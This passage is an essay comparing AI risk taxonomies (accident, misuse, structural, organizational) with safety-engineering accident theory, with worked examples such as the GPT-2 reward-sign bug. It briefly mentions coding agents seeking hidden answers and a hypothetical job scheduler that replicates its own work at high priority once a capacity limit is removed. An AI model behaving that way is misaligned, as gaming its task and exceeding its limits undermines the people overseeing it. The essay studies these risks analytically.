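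In one sentence under accidents, Karnofsky wrote that institutions may not take enough precautions if they end up "racing" to deploy powerful AI. He also had a third heading, "Other risks", for the effects of widespread use, such as job losses and greater inequality. He expected to focus less on these because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected. Open Philanthropy's page lists all three kinds of risk as "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects". The third category is therefore as old as the other two, but it began as a catch-all that a funder gave lower priority.

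Amodei and colleagues thanked Karnofsky for helpful discussions and, like him, separated accidents from misuse, which they called "abuse". In a footnote, they distinguished abuse from security. A criminal who trains a "smart hacker" program to break into websites is abusing machine learning, while one who fools a face recognition system is attacking somebody else's software, which is a security problem.

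In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017), Lee Sharkey argued that people should say "accident" more often, because "AI risk" made sceptics think of science fiction, while nobody could deny that machines have accidents. He put racist algorithms, the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 and a runaway superintelligence on a single scale, so that sceptics and believers would disagree only about how far up the scale to worry. The flash crash is an odd example, because trading programs belonging to many firms reacted to one another, and it is hard to say whose poor design was at fault. Perrow's account of unexpected interactions seems to suit it better. Sharkey also distinguished risks that could arise from the intended use of AI if people failed to coordinate.

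In February 2018 a group of 26 people, including Dafoe as well as Amodei and Steinhardt from the 2016 paper, published the main report on misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They covered only cases in which someone uses or compromises an AI system to undermine the security of others, and left unintended harm to the field of AI safety. They also excluded what they called system-level threats, which come from the way non-malicious actors affect one another. Their examples were a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups and a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons act too fast. They considered these threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the scope of the report.

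To guard against misuse, Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI researchers borrow from fields with more experience of technologies that can do both good and harm, chiefly computer security. They listed practices to copy, such as hiring people to attack one's own system and reporting weaknesses to the maker before publishing them. The 2016 paper on accidents had no similar list of practices to borrow from safety engineering.

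If risks are divided only into accidents and malicious use, a race between companies has no obvious place. Avin (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a lecture in Cambridge on 1 March, drew a grid with a column for each category and put "race dynamics" under malicious use. Companies can race without wishing anyone harm, so that label doesn't fit, but "accident" would not have been much better.

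The lecture also describes an imaginary accident. A large technology company trains a program to assign computing jobs to machines, rewarding it for finishing high-priority jobs quickly. The program does well in tests, and the company starts using it. A few months later the system begins to run out of memory, so an engineer replaces its fixed capacity with one that grows with demand. The program is itself a computing job, and with the limit gone it starts more and more copies of its own work at very high priority. Avin puts this under short-term accidents, after a list of technical problems with specification and robustness, but the organization matters more than that label suggests. One technical repair would be to improve the reward. But the fixed capacity had been acting as a safeguard, perhaps without anyone's knowledge, and Leveson would ask why the engineer could remove it without hearing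 from the people who had trained the program.

### The last link in a causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were political scientists writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. They accepted that talk of accidents and misuse had been useful, but complained that people who think in these terms tend to look only at the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Such people will propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for offenders. The chain of causes is often much longer, with more places to intervene.

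Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the railways of 1914. On one well-known interpretation of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as their designers intended, and a government that used them to defend itself was hardly misusing them, yet they may have helped to start the war and make it larger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. Even if the timetables played only a small part, the example shows that a technology can do harm without malfunctioning or being misused.

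Accident theorists would recognize the complaint, since they also look for causes before the last mistake. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a short causal chain as typical of the accident perspective, whereas safety scientists had learned to trace long causal chains by studying accidents.

### Changing one agent's behaviour

To separate the perspectives, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would have to change for the harm not to happen. From the misuse perspective, the answer is a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and from the accident perspective it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. In both cases, a single agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same whatever any one agent did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where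 it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose ten firms each have a 5% chance of releasing a disastrous AI system in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If one firm becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to

$$1 - 0.95^{9} \approx 0.37.$$

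If the extra care slows this firm down and a hastier newcomer takes its customers, the chance goes back to 40%. A rule that halved the risk at all ten firms would bring it down to about 22%. If the market had only one firm and no newcomers, that firm could remove the whole 5% by itself. Whether the same carelessness passes the test therefore depends on how many others could be careless.

The test is harder to apply to a single organization, because the answer depends on what one counts as an agent. One manager at Babcock & Wilcox could probably have prevented the Three Mile Island accident by sending out the engineer's instructions. By this test the cause was not structural, though the accident is one of the standard cases in organizational accident theory. If Vaughan is right about Challenger, another manager working under the same procedures would also have approved the launch, which makes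 the cause structural. But if NASA as a whole counts as one agent, it could have changed its procedures, and the cause is not structural.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not settle this. Their examples of agents are individuals, and they count career pressure inside Uber as part of the structure, which suggests they would count NASA's procedures as structure too. But most of the essay is about rivalry between companies or countries, and it has little on how work and information move within one organization.

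### AI's effect on structure

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that situation can also change how people build and use AI.

Their main example of AI changing the situation is nuclear deterrence. A country deters attack by keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike, such as those on submarines that the enemy can't find. AI might help a rival collect and analyse enough data to track those submarines. Suppose that during a crisis a government sees a 20% chance that its rival will strike first. If nine in ten such strikes would leave it able to retaliate, waiting carries a $0.2 \times 0.1 = 2\%$ risk of losing its deterrent. If better tracking cuts that to four in ten, the risk rises to $0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$, and striking first starts to look safer than waiting. The rival can make the same calculation, so each government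 has more reason to fear the other, and the estimated chance of a first strike rises above 20%.

The war could begin without any AI system taking part in the fighting. No system would have malfunctioned, and both governments might be acting in self-defence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They mention several other possible effects of the same kind:

- If AI helps attackers more than defenders in computer security, countries have more reason to break into each other's networks early.
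- If it favours large companies, markets may become monopolies.
- If it makes personal data easier to collect and sell, people may lose privacy.

None of this is an accident in Perrow's sense, since nothing has to break down. The nuclear war, at least, could come closer to Leveson's definition of an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. But her methods start from a system that somebody is responsible for controlling, and nobody controls the relations between two nuclear powers, so accident theory would have been of limited help with this half of the essay.

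### Structure's effect on AI

It is more useful on the other half, where existing incentives lead people to take risks with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include risks here that "might look initially like straightforward cases of accidents or misuse". Their domestic example is the Tempe crash, though they got some of the facts wrong, and their international example is autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that such weapons could fail dangerously, but thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

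Rasmussen's account of drift covers this kind of pressure and would have added to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. They describe people who trade safety for performance and seem to know it, whereas Rasmussen's ferry operators could take on a risk without knowing it.

The essay does not mention Rasmussen, Perrow, Turner, Vaughan, Reason or Leveson, but it does call for help from outside AI. It notes that people who work on misuse look to fields such as biotechnology for lessons, while people who work on accidents look to machine learning scientists and engineers, and it calls for social scientists and historians to join both groups. It describes these scholars as having spent their careers on how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them, "from climate change to segregation to war". Explosions and plane crashes would also fit that list. The invitation includes sociologists of accidents, since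 they are social scientists, but it is to study structure. The essay does not indicate that anyone outside machine learning already had theories of accidents.

The 2019 essay defines accident risks as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". This is broader than the 2016 definition because it doesn't require poor design, but it still depends on how the machine behaves. Suppose a hospital buys a well-made diagnostic program and then halves the time its doctors have to check the results, and a patient dies after a rare error of a kind the maker had warned about. A safety engineer would investigate the death as an accident and soon examine the doctors' schedule. Under the 2019 definitions, the death might not be an accident, because the program behaved as its maker said it would, and the schedule would count as a structural risk.

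The focus on structure also changes the proposed remedies. Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation and legal liability, and they think the biggest obstacle is usually a regulator without enough money or expertise. Between countries, no authority can impose rules, so governments have to agree on limits, monitor compliance, and punish violations. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that governments have done this before. These are sensible proposals for dealing with rivalry, but they are less useful for problems a laboratory could fix itself, such as a night shift that cannot reach anyone with the authority to stop a training run.

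### A perspective or a category

Writers soon began to treat "structural risk" as a separate type and to ask what share of AI risk was structural. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke, writing with Jess Whittlestone, argued that this question makes little sense, because structure was meant to be a perspective one can take on any risk. A careless release of a dangerous model may be an accident and also have structural causes, such as the company's fear of falling behind. One can sensibly ask how much of a given risk better incentives would remove, but the shares for accidents, misuse and structure will not add up to 100%.

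Clarke also suggested clearer names for the two directions of influence. "AI risks with structural causes" include cases where competent, well-meaning people gradually hand over control to AI systems because those who refuse would lose economically or militarily. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include the nuclear example, where the final harm need not involve AI.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* was followed by a reply to a reader in which its author said the concept now seemed to add mostly "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Since things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often all three, the author thought people should simply keep all three in mind. One could still call a risk an accident if it came mostly from incompetence and structural if it came mostly from incentives, but nobody can say what "mostly" means. This is a reasonable conclusion,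 but like the 2019 essay it leaves out some causes of failure. The Thiokol engineers who warned against launching Challenger were neither malicious nor incompetent, and the scattered information Turner described can stay scattered even where everyone has good incentives to share it.

### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher whom Amodei and colleagues had thanked for comments on the 2016 paper, attacked the distinction more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). "X-risk" is existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction. Krueger thought that most of it was structural, like climate change. He expected companies to deploy dangerous systems recklessly because they gain from doing so while others bear much of the risk. He argued that calling the result an accident would absolve them by suggesting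 that nobody could have foreseen it, and that calling it misuse would also be wrong because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, he wrote, are somewhat selfish and will accept a little of this risk for a large personal benefit.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later led a Google DeepMind paper on the subject, replied that people do assign blame for accidents involving products. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

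Other readers sided with Shah, using examples from engineering. The commenter johnswentworth associated industrial accidents with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated". Another pointed out that President Carter's commission had "the Accident at Three Mile Island" in its name and went on to assign plenty of blame. A third, commenting on a blog post seven years after the 2016 paper, recalled that in aviation any loss of this kind is an accident, and added from memory that Leveson defines the word as something like an unplanned and undesired loss.

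Krueger's supporters had evidence too. One of them noted that people in road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that the driver is not to blame. Landsberg of the NTSB objected to it after the Tempe crash for a similar reason. All of this evidence is about how a few people hear the word, and nobody in the thread had a survey. Engineers and the general public probably hear it differently.

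Krueger's complaint that "accident" implies nobody was careless doesn't fit the 2016 definition well. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as harm that may arise when, among other things, people "are not careful about the learning process", so carelessness is one of their conditions. Krueger himself thought the paper had probably been right to simplify. In later additions to the post, he explained that he objected mainly to using accident and misuse as a dichotomy, and that people who use the word "accident" often proceed as if the outcome had been unforeseeable.

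Steven Byrnes thought the word "accident" was compatible with blame, but he agreed with Krueger about the dichotomy. He imagined two countries at war, each with a powerful AI system that does what its generals want, in which everyone dies in the crossfire. Neither system has gone wrong, and neither side is necessarily misusing its own. But Byrnes also wanted a term for systems that do things their designers never wanted, because newcomers kept assuming that he was worried about villains. *Proposal*, a post from the same year, recommended "accident risk" for this purpose, using "accident" as in an industrial accident with heavy machinery.

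A reader of Clarke's post offered a more precise vocabulary, taken from law:

- intent, when someone wants the harm;
- oblique intent, when they know it will follow from what they want;
- recklessness, when they know that it may follow;
- negligence, when they should have known that it might;
- accident, when nobody could have expected them to know.

This scale is better than either word for deciding who should pay. NASA's managers knew the O-rings could fail, so the Challenger launch might count as reckless. The company that never sent the instructions before Three Mile Island might be negligent. On this scale, neither disaster was an accident. But the scale measures what people knew, and an investigator usually wants to know why they knew so little, or why they went ahead despite what they knew. In safety science, calling an event an "accident" leaves that question open until the inquiry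 is over. Krueger was right that some readers take the word as a verdict, and a writer who uses it in the broader sense would do well to say so.

### Later schemes

Structural risk soon acquired its own literature, including Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), which is devoted to its dynamics. It also appears as a category in the safety plans of at least one large developer, Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, sets out how the company intended to prevent AI from significantly harming humanity. The paper drops the word "accident" and divides what it had covered into misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, in which it causes harm without knowing that it will.

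The coding agents that search for hidden answers would probably count as misaligned under this scheme, and the vacuum cleaner that scrubs clean terrazzo would be making a mistake. The classification depends largely on what a machine can be said to know. Shah and colleagues admit they use "know" very broadly, so that it covers, for example, a bias the system has learned without any sign of deliberation.

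They define structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organizations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. This is the 2019 test with AI systems added to the list of agents. They name "incentives, culture, etc." as the main driver.

The paper covers neither mistakes nor structural risks. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each may need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone. They leave out mistakes because they trust "standard safety engineering practices", such as testing. They write that these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they grant that this is partly because their threshold for severe harm is so high. The Bhopal disaster killed thousands of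 people and would probably fall below it. Leveson would object to the example of testing, since the Mars Polar Lander was lost even though every part met its specification. Shah and colleagues do suggest other precautions against mistakes, such as releasing a system in stages and keeping it away from situations with extreme stakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote for governments, keeps to three groups of risks. The table compares the schemes. Its last column is inferred from the definitions, because none of the three schemes has a heading for organizational failure.

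| Scheme | Someone intends the harm | The system goes wrong | No single culprit | Where an organizational failure would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Misuse | Accidents | Structure | Structure, if incentives explain it |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Misuse | Misalignment, mistakes | Structural risks | Structural risks, if no one person could have prevented it; otherwise unclear |
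| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks | Probably malfunctions, if the system fails as a result |

An example in the 2025 paper shows how its categories can miss an organizational failure. An AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake. The agent would make the same mistake if the electricity company had cancelled inspections to save money and its records still described the line as sound, but better training would not have revealed the fault. By their definition, the harm is not structural if a single manager could have restored the inspections, though it might be if every electricity company had cut them under the same pressure on prices.

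Reason would call the cancelled inspections a latent hole in the company's defences, regardless of how many other companies had the same one. Under the three schemes in the table, an analyst has to find out whether the company's competitors were equally careless before deciding what kind of risk the cancelled inspections were. Dan Hendrycks and others did give "organizational risks" their own category in 2023.

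## How far AI safety research has used accident theory

Other researchers brought accident theory into AI safety before Hendrycks and his co-authors did. Since 2016, researchers have compared AI systems with nuclear plants, built frameworks on Perrow's ideas and tried Leveson's hazard analysis on machine learning products. Most borrowed a concept and argued from it. A few carried out an analysis, but there is still very little evidence that these ideas make AI systems safer.

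### Four reference lists

Reference lists roughly indicate which fields writers consider relevant. The reference lists of four technical agendas for AI safety from 2015 to 2017 include no work by Perrow, Turner, Reason, Vaughan, Rasmussen, Leveson, Weick or La Porte, eight theorists who wrote much of the literature on organizational accidents.

Two of the four are the research priorities of Russell and colleagues and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Taylor (2016) wrote with three co-authors for MIRI, came out about five weeks after "Concrete Problems". It describes eight research topics meant for much more capable systems, such as how to build an agent that settles for a good-enough result. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explained how these topics related to the Google agenda. The fourth, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), turned problems of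 the same kind into simple grid games for testing learning agents.

| Agenda | Works listed | Works by the eight theorists | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 85 | 0 | A model of how people and automation share tasks |
| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | 0 | Sculley and colleagues on maintaining machine learning software |
| Taylor | about 110 | 0 | A survey of statistical models for risk analysis and maintenance |
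| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | about 90 | 0 | A newspaper report on the diesel emissions scandal |

The main report on misuse would be a poor addition to the table, because Brundage and colleagues deliberately left unintended harm to others.

None of the roughly 460 references in the four agendas is to a work by these eight people. This doesn't show that the researchers were unaware of accident theory, since someone can know Perrow's book well and not cite it. Ideas can also spread without credit, and the entry on people and automation comes from human factors research, a field closely related to accident theory. The choice of eight names is partly arbitrary, though adding Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with nuclear weapons, would not change any of the numbers. Nor do the zeros show that these researchers were unusually narrow, because machine learning papers on other subjects probably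 cite few sociologists either. Citations are also an unreliable measure of use, since some later papers cite Perrow at length and do little with his theory.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* is a good example of what the field was building at the time. In one game, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms on the game. Both found the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning and made no use of the distance. The game demonstrates the safe exploration problem clearly and repeatably, which no sociologist of accidents could have done.

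*AI Safety Gridworlds* reports training each algorithm 20 times from different random starting points and dropping the worst five runs, because one of the algorithms occasionally collapsed. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but an accident investigator would probably have started with the discarded runs. AI safety and accident research do agree on one point, since the paper warns that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

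### Two publications from early 2016

Researchers writing an agenda in the spring of 2016 could have found Perrow's normal accident theory in recent work on autonomous weapons. In February, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which applies the theory to weapons that select their own targets. One of its cases is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) draws on Scharre's account. The equipment for telling friend from foe failed, and the crews, who were supposed to check the machine's decisions, had become used to approving them. Scharre also warned that while a soldier may notice a mistake after one shot, a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it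 ran out of ammunition.

Kush Varshney of IBM made a similar connection from inside machine learning. His *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* appeared in January 2016. It defines safety as the reduction of two things, the risk of harm and the uncertainty that remains when nobody knows the odds. Varshney took four strategies from general safety engineering and looked for a machine learning version of each:

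- Inherently safe design removes the hazard altogether. A developer can choose a model that people are able to inspect, and leave out data that has no causal bearing on the question.
- A safety reserve is a margin, like the spare strength in a bridge cable. A developer can train a model to do tolerably well on the worst plausible mix of cases instead of very well on the average one.
- A system that fails safely stops before it does damage. A classifier can decline to answer when it is unsure and pass the case to a person.
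- Procedural safeguards include warnings, training and audits. Varshney also suggested opening data and code to public inspection.

The value of declining to answer is easy to work out. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 5% of all cases, but in 30% of the hardest tenth. If it passes that tenth to a person, its error rate on the rest falls to

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.1 \times 0.3}{0.9} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2%. This assumes that the classifier can tell which cases are hard, which is exactly what it may fail to do when the data changes. It also leaves out the person who gets the hard cases. The operator in Tempe was a safeguard of this kind, and an organizational theorist would want to know how busy the person is and how many easy cases came before.

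"Concrete Problems" cites neither Scharre nor Varshney among its 170 references. Scharre was in personal contact with two of its authors soon afterwards, if not before. He wrote the 2018 report on misuse with Amodei, Steinhardt and 23 others. The others included Roman Yampolskiy and Helen Toner, who both went on to write about AI accidents.

### Perrow's argument applied to AI

Maas, a legal scholar in Copenhagen, made the most detailed early comparison between AI and the systems Perrow had studied. He argued that large, cascading errors in AI systems are inevitable, and gave four reasons.

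The systems are complex and opaque. Programmers generally make 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, so a program of 100,000 lines could start with several thousand, and a neural network adds behaviour that no one can formally verify. The systems are also so fast that an error on a trading floor or in a computer network may spread before anyone notices it, which makes a supervisor with a stop button of limited use. The people in charge have aims other than safety. A team with a deadline would rather not report a small anomaly, and a company may keep quiet about an incident because the details could reveal how its system works. Competition makes these problems worse, most of all between armies, where two automated systems might escalate a clash within seconds.

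Maas allows for exceptions. A court that uses a biased program to help decide sentences has a serious problem, but the process is slow and involves people, so officials have time to spot errors. In medicine and transport, everyone involved benefits from safe operation and so has a reason to share what they learn.

This is a fair use of Perrow's idea of tight coupling, but Maas treats complexity more loosely. Perrow meant that parts affect each other in unexpected ways, while Maas often means that nobody can see how a single part works. A system can have either property without the other. A neural network that reads X-rays and prints a suggestion for a doctor is opaque, but it has few connections through which a fault could spread. Trading programs that are each simple enough for any programmer to understand can still interact in ways that nobody expects. An analyst who treats opacity as complexity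 would worry about the X-ray reader and might overlook the trading programs.

He is also careless with his examples. He lists the Challenger and Columbia disasters among the events people have applied the theory to, but cites Perrow's 1984 book, which predates both. Perrow did not think Challenger was a normal accident.

Airlines and chemical plants learn a great deal from near misses, but Maas observes that for some AI systems it may be unclear what a near miss would look like. This point deserved more attention than it received. An engineer can recognize the trace left by a relief valve that sticks for a minute and then closes, but when a neural network gives the right answer for a bad reason, the log contains only the right answer. Developers may therefore get few warnings before a serious failure, and they would then trust a good record more than they should.

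Maas calls his remedies "largely speculative". He suggests that regulators look for ways to slow AI systems down or loosen the connections between them, encourage companies to use different designs so that one flaw does not affect all of them at once, and promote the sharing of incident reports. He warns against relying on a human supervisor, who may serve mainly to take the blame. These suggestions follow sensibly from the theory, but the paper contains no data, and Maas leaves it to later research to determine which kinds of AI system are most prone to such accidents.

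Five years later, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy returned to the same theory in *Viewpoint*. They added that AI systems would become more tightly coupled as they spread, because different algorithms would start to interact directly. They read Perrow as saying that major accidents are "nearly unavoidable" in such systems if people run them for long enough.

Without a rate, that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If a system has a 1% chance of a major accident each year, the chance of at least one in a century is

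$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An accident with a 0.01% chance of happening each year has about a 1% chance of happening within a century. That accident and one with a much higher yearly chance are both unavoidable in the very long run, but a government would treat them quite differently. Neither essay estimates a rate for AI accidents, and Perrow's theory offers no way to estimate one.

### Reliable organizations and their machines

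Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, had given feedback on the 2015 research priorities. He drew on the work of Perrow's opponents, the Berkeley researchers who studied organizations with few accidents. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) starts by observing that human organizations deploy every AI system, so the people and the machine have to be reliable together. His note, only a few pages long, summarizes the five attributes of high-reliability organizations and draws three lessons from them.

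The first lesson is that AI systems should take on the five attributes themselves. They should watch for anomalies and near misses in their own behaviour and in that of the human team. They should combine several different models, so that an error in one does less harm. They should identify each team member's strengths, so that they can send a problem to the right person. These are useful aims for a designer, but Maas's question about near misses applies here too, because a machine cannot report a near miss if nobody can say what would count as one. Reason's warning about shared causes also applies, because several models trained on the same photographs may well make the same mistakes.

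According to the second lesson, nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. Dietterich illustrates this with face recognition. The police in South Wales used it at 15 public events, where it led them to 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and also raised 2,451 false alarms. The share of alarms that were wrong was

$$\frac{2451}{2451 + 234} \approx 0.913.$$

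Dietterich calls this a false alarm rate of 91.3%, meaning the share of alarms that were false. The share of innocent people whom the system flagged depends on how many faces the cameras scanned, and was no doubt far smaller. Officers at a stadium can check each alarm before they act, and with careful procedures the police could probably use the system well. American police forces had also considered putting the same technology into body cameras, but an officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to consider that the alarm is probably false.

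This is the best argument in the note because it uses accident theory to reach a decision. The software is the same in both places, so accuracy tests alone would give an engineer no reason to approve one use and reject the other. Asking what the organization can do with an alarm would give the engineer a reason.

The third lesson is riskier. Dietterich wants AI systems to monitor the human team for complacency, overconfidence and hubris, and to be able to halt operations when they detect them, just as any sailor on an aircraft carrier may stop a landing. His own face recognition example suggests what could go wrong. Suppose a crew is dangerously overconfident on 1 shift in 100, and the detector flags 90% of those shifts but also 5% of the ordinary ones. Over 10,000 shifts it would halt work 585 times, and 495 of those halts would be false alarms. A crew that saw about five false alarms in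 every six halts would soon learn to ignore the detector or switch it off. On Perrow's account, the detector would also be one more part that can fail.

Dietterich did no study of his own, and the evidence closest to AI in his note comes from Scharre's later book *Army of None*. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried a partly automatic defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Scharre reports that the navy afterwards adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers. This shows that an organization can change its habits around an automated weapon. It is harder to tell whether the change made the ships safer, because such disasters were already rare.

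### Frameworks for whole classes of risk

In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who has criticized the split between accidents and misuse, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. It widens the usual picture of one designer and one agent to cover AI systems that serve several people or institutions with different interests. This brings it closer to organizations than the vase problem is, but its starting points are still technical. The related research agendas it describes are technical ones, including the 2015 priorities and "Concrete Problems", and it explains how its own directions differ from theirs.

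Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, took more from accident theory. They used normal accident theory, high-reliability theory and open systems theory, which studies an organization through its exchanges with its surroundings, to build a framework for judging the risks of a given application of AI. They added principles from AI safety to account for the special risks of more intelligent systems. Following Perrow, they look at the properties of a system that is close to an accident instead of searching for a single root cause. Two companies that use the same model may face very different risks if one has time to correct an error and the other does not.

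Researchers could test this framework blind, as they could Perrow's own theory, by rating AI applications before looking at the accident records. The AI Incident Database would supply the accidents, but it lists only failures, so the researchers would also need a sample of similar systems that had run for as long without trouble.

Advice to governments still commonly explained accidents in technical terms. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) warned policymakers that AI failures could cripple power plants, hospitals and financial markets. Its summary traces the danger to the fragility of modern machine learning, which can fail unpredictably and bring down the system around it, whereas Perrow would ask why that system was so easy to bring down.

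In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made the broadest use of the older literature. They sort the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AI systems. They open the chapter on organizational risks with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argue that disasters can happen even where people are competent and mean well. This category covers catastrophes that a laboratory could cause even without rivals or enemies, and it gives organizational failures the settled place they lacked in the scheme of accidents, misuse and structure.

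Hendrycks and his co-authors take from Perrow the idea that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid. They take their remedies largely from others, combining the safety culture described by the high-reliability school with the layered defences of Reason's Swiss cheese model. Their recommendations to AI companies include bringing in outside testers, releasing systems in stages and setting up internal audits. Perrow doubted that better management could do much for the most dangerous systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore accept his diagnosis but reject his conclusion, and their chapter doesn't settle his dispute with the high-reliability school. Williams and Yampolskiy face the same difficulty. In practice, one can use Perrow's work to decide where to be careful and high-reliability research to decide how. But someone still has to consider whether any amount of care would make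 a given system safe enough.

The chapter's evidence consists of examples, mostly from nuclear power, spaceflight and biology. One comes from an AI laboratory and is small enough to analyse completely.

### One night's training, step by step

In 2019 a team at OpenAI, including Amodei and Christiano, was using hired raters' comparisons of text to train the language model GPT-2 to write what they preferred. The team had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. Then someone reorganized the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the lowest-rated text earned the highest reward. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The team reported the episode in *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences*.

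In the vocabulary of 2016, this is a wrong objective function. A simple check before each run would have been enough to prevent it. The program would score one text that everyone considers good and one that everyone considers bad, and not start if the bad one scored higher.

An analyst using STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, would begin with what the team wants to avoid and work back to a requirement. For this training run, one line of the analysis could look like this:

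| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | Raters have to read offensive text all night, and the team wastes the computing time |
| Hazard | Training continues while the model learns the opposite of what the team wants |
| Control action | Stopping the run |
| Unsafe control action | Nobody stops the run when explicit text fills the samples |
| How this could come about | The raters see the text but cannot stop the run, and the researchers can stop it but are asleep |
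| Requirement | Any rater can pause the run, and a pause alerts a researcher on call |

The table does not include the reversed sign, and the requirement would work just as well if the cause were corrupted data or a computer fault. But the table would not have shown which line of code to correct.

The unsafe control action in the table is only one of the four kinds that STPA considers. A researcher might also stop the run too late, after the raters had gone through hundreds of explicit texts. The pause might be too short, if the program restarted by itself before anyone had found the cause. The team could prevent this by requiring a person to approve each restart. Or someone might stop the run when nothing is wrong. If there are 20 raters, and each has a 1% chance of pausing a healthy run on a given night, the chance of at least one needless pause is

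$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

The team would lose part of almost one night in five. It could require two raters to agree before the run stops, which would make needless pauses rare, but then a single alert rater could not stop it. The method does not settle this choice, but it makes the choice clear to the team before the run starts.

A full analysis would also examine the team's managers, who control when the team may train a model unattended. They can be wrong about the risk in the same way as the operators at Three Mile Island were wrong about how much water was in the reactor. The faulty reward in this case produced fluent text, but managers may believe that a faulty reward produces gibberish, which would be easy to notice and harmless.

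The OpenAI team arrived at much the same requirement without STPA, comparing the missing safeguard to the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the assembly line. That they didn't need STPA counts a little against the method, but they found the requirement only after the incident, and STPA is meant for finding such requirements beforehand.

### Studies that used the methods

Roel Dobbe, who had reread the 2016 categories with Raji, made the most direct case for Leveson's approach in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The chapter draws seven lessons for AI from her work and offers tools for each. His central claim is that design choices in the model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. He says an analyst must also consider the setting in which people use the system, everyone it affects, and the institutions around it, including their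 informal habits and written rules. Dobbe adopts a whole way of working from safety engineering, whereas Maas and Dietterich had adopted only an argument. His lessons rest on Leveson's experience with older kinds of software, however, and the chapter does not test them on AI.

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in the machine learning industry. They asked how the practitioners handled social and ethical risks, then showed them STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis. An engineer using the older method goes through a process step by step, asks how each step could fail, and rates how bad the result would be.

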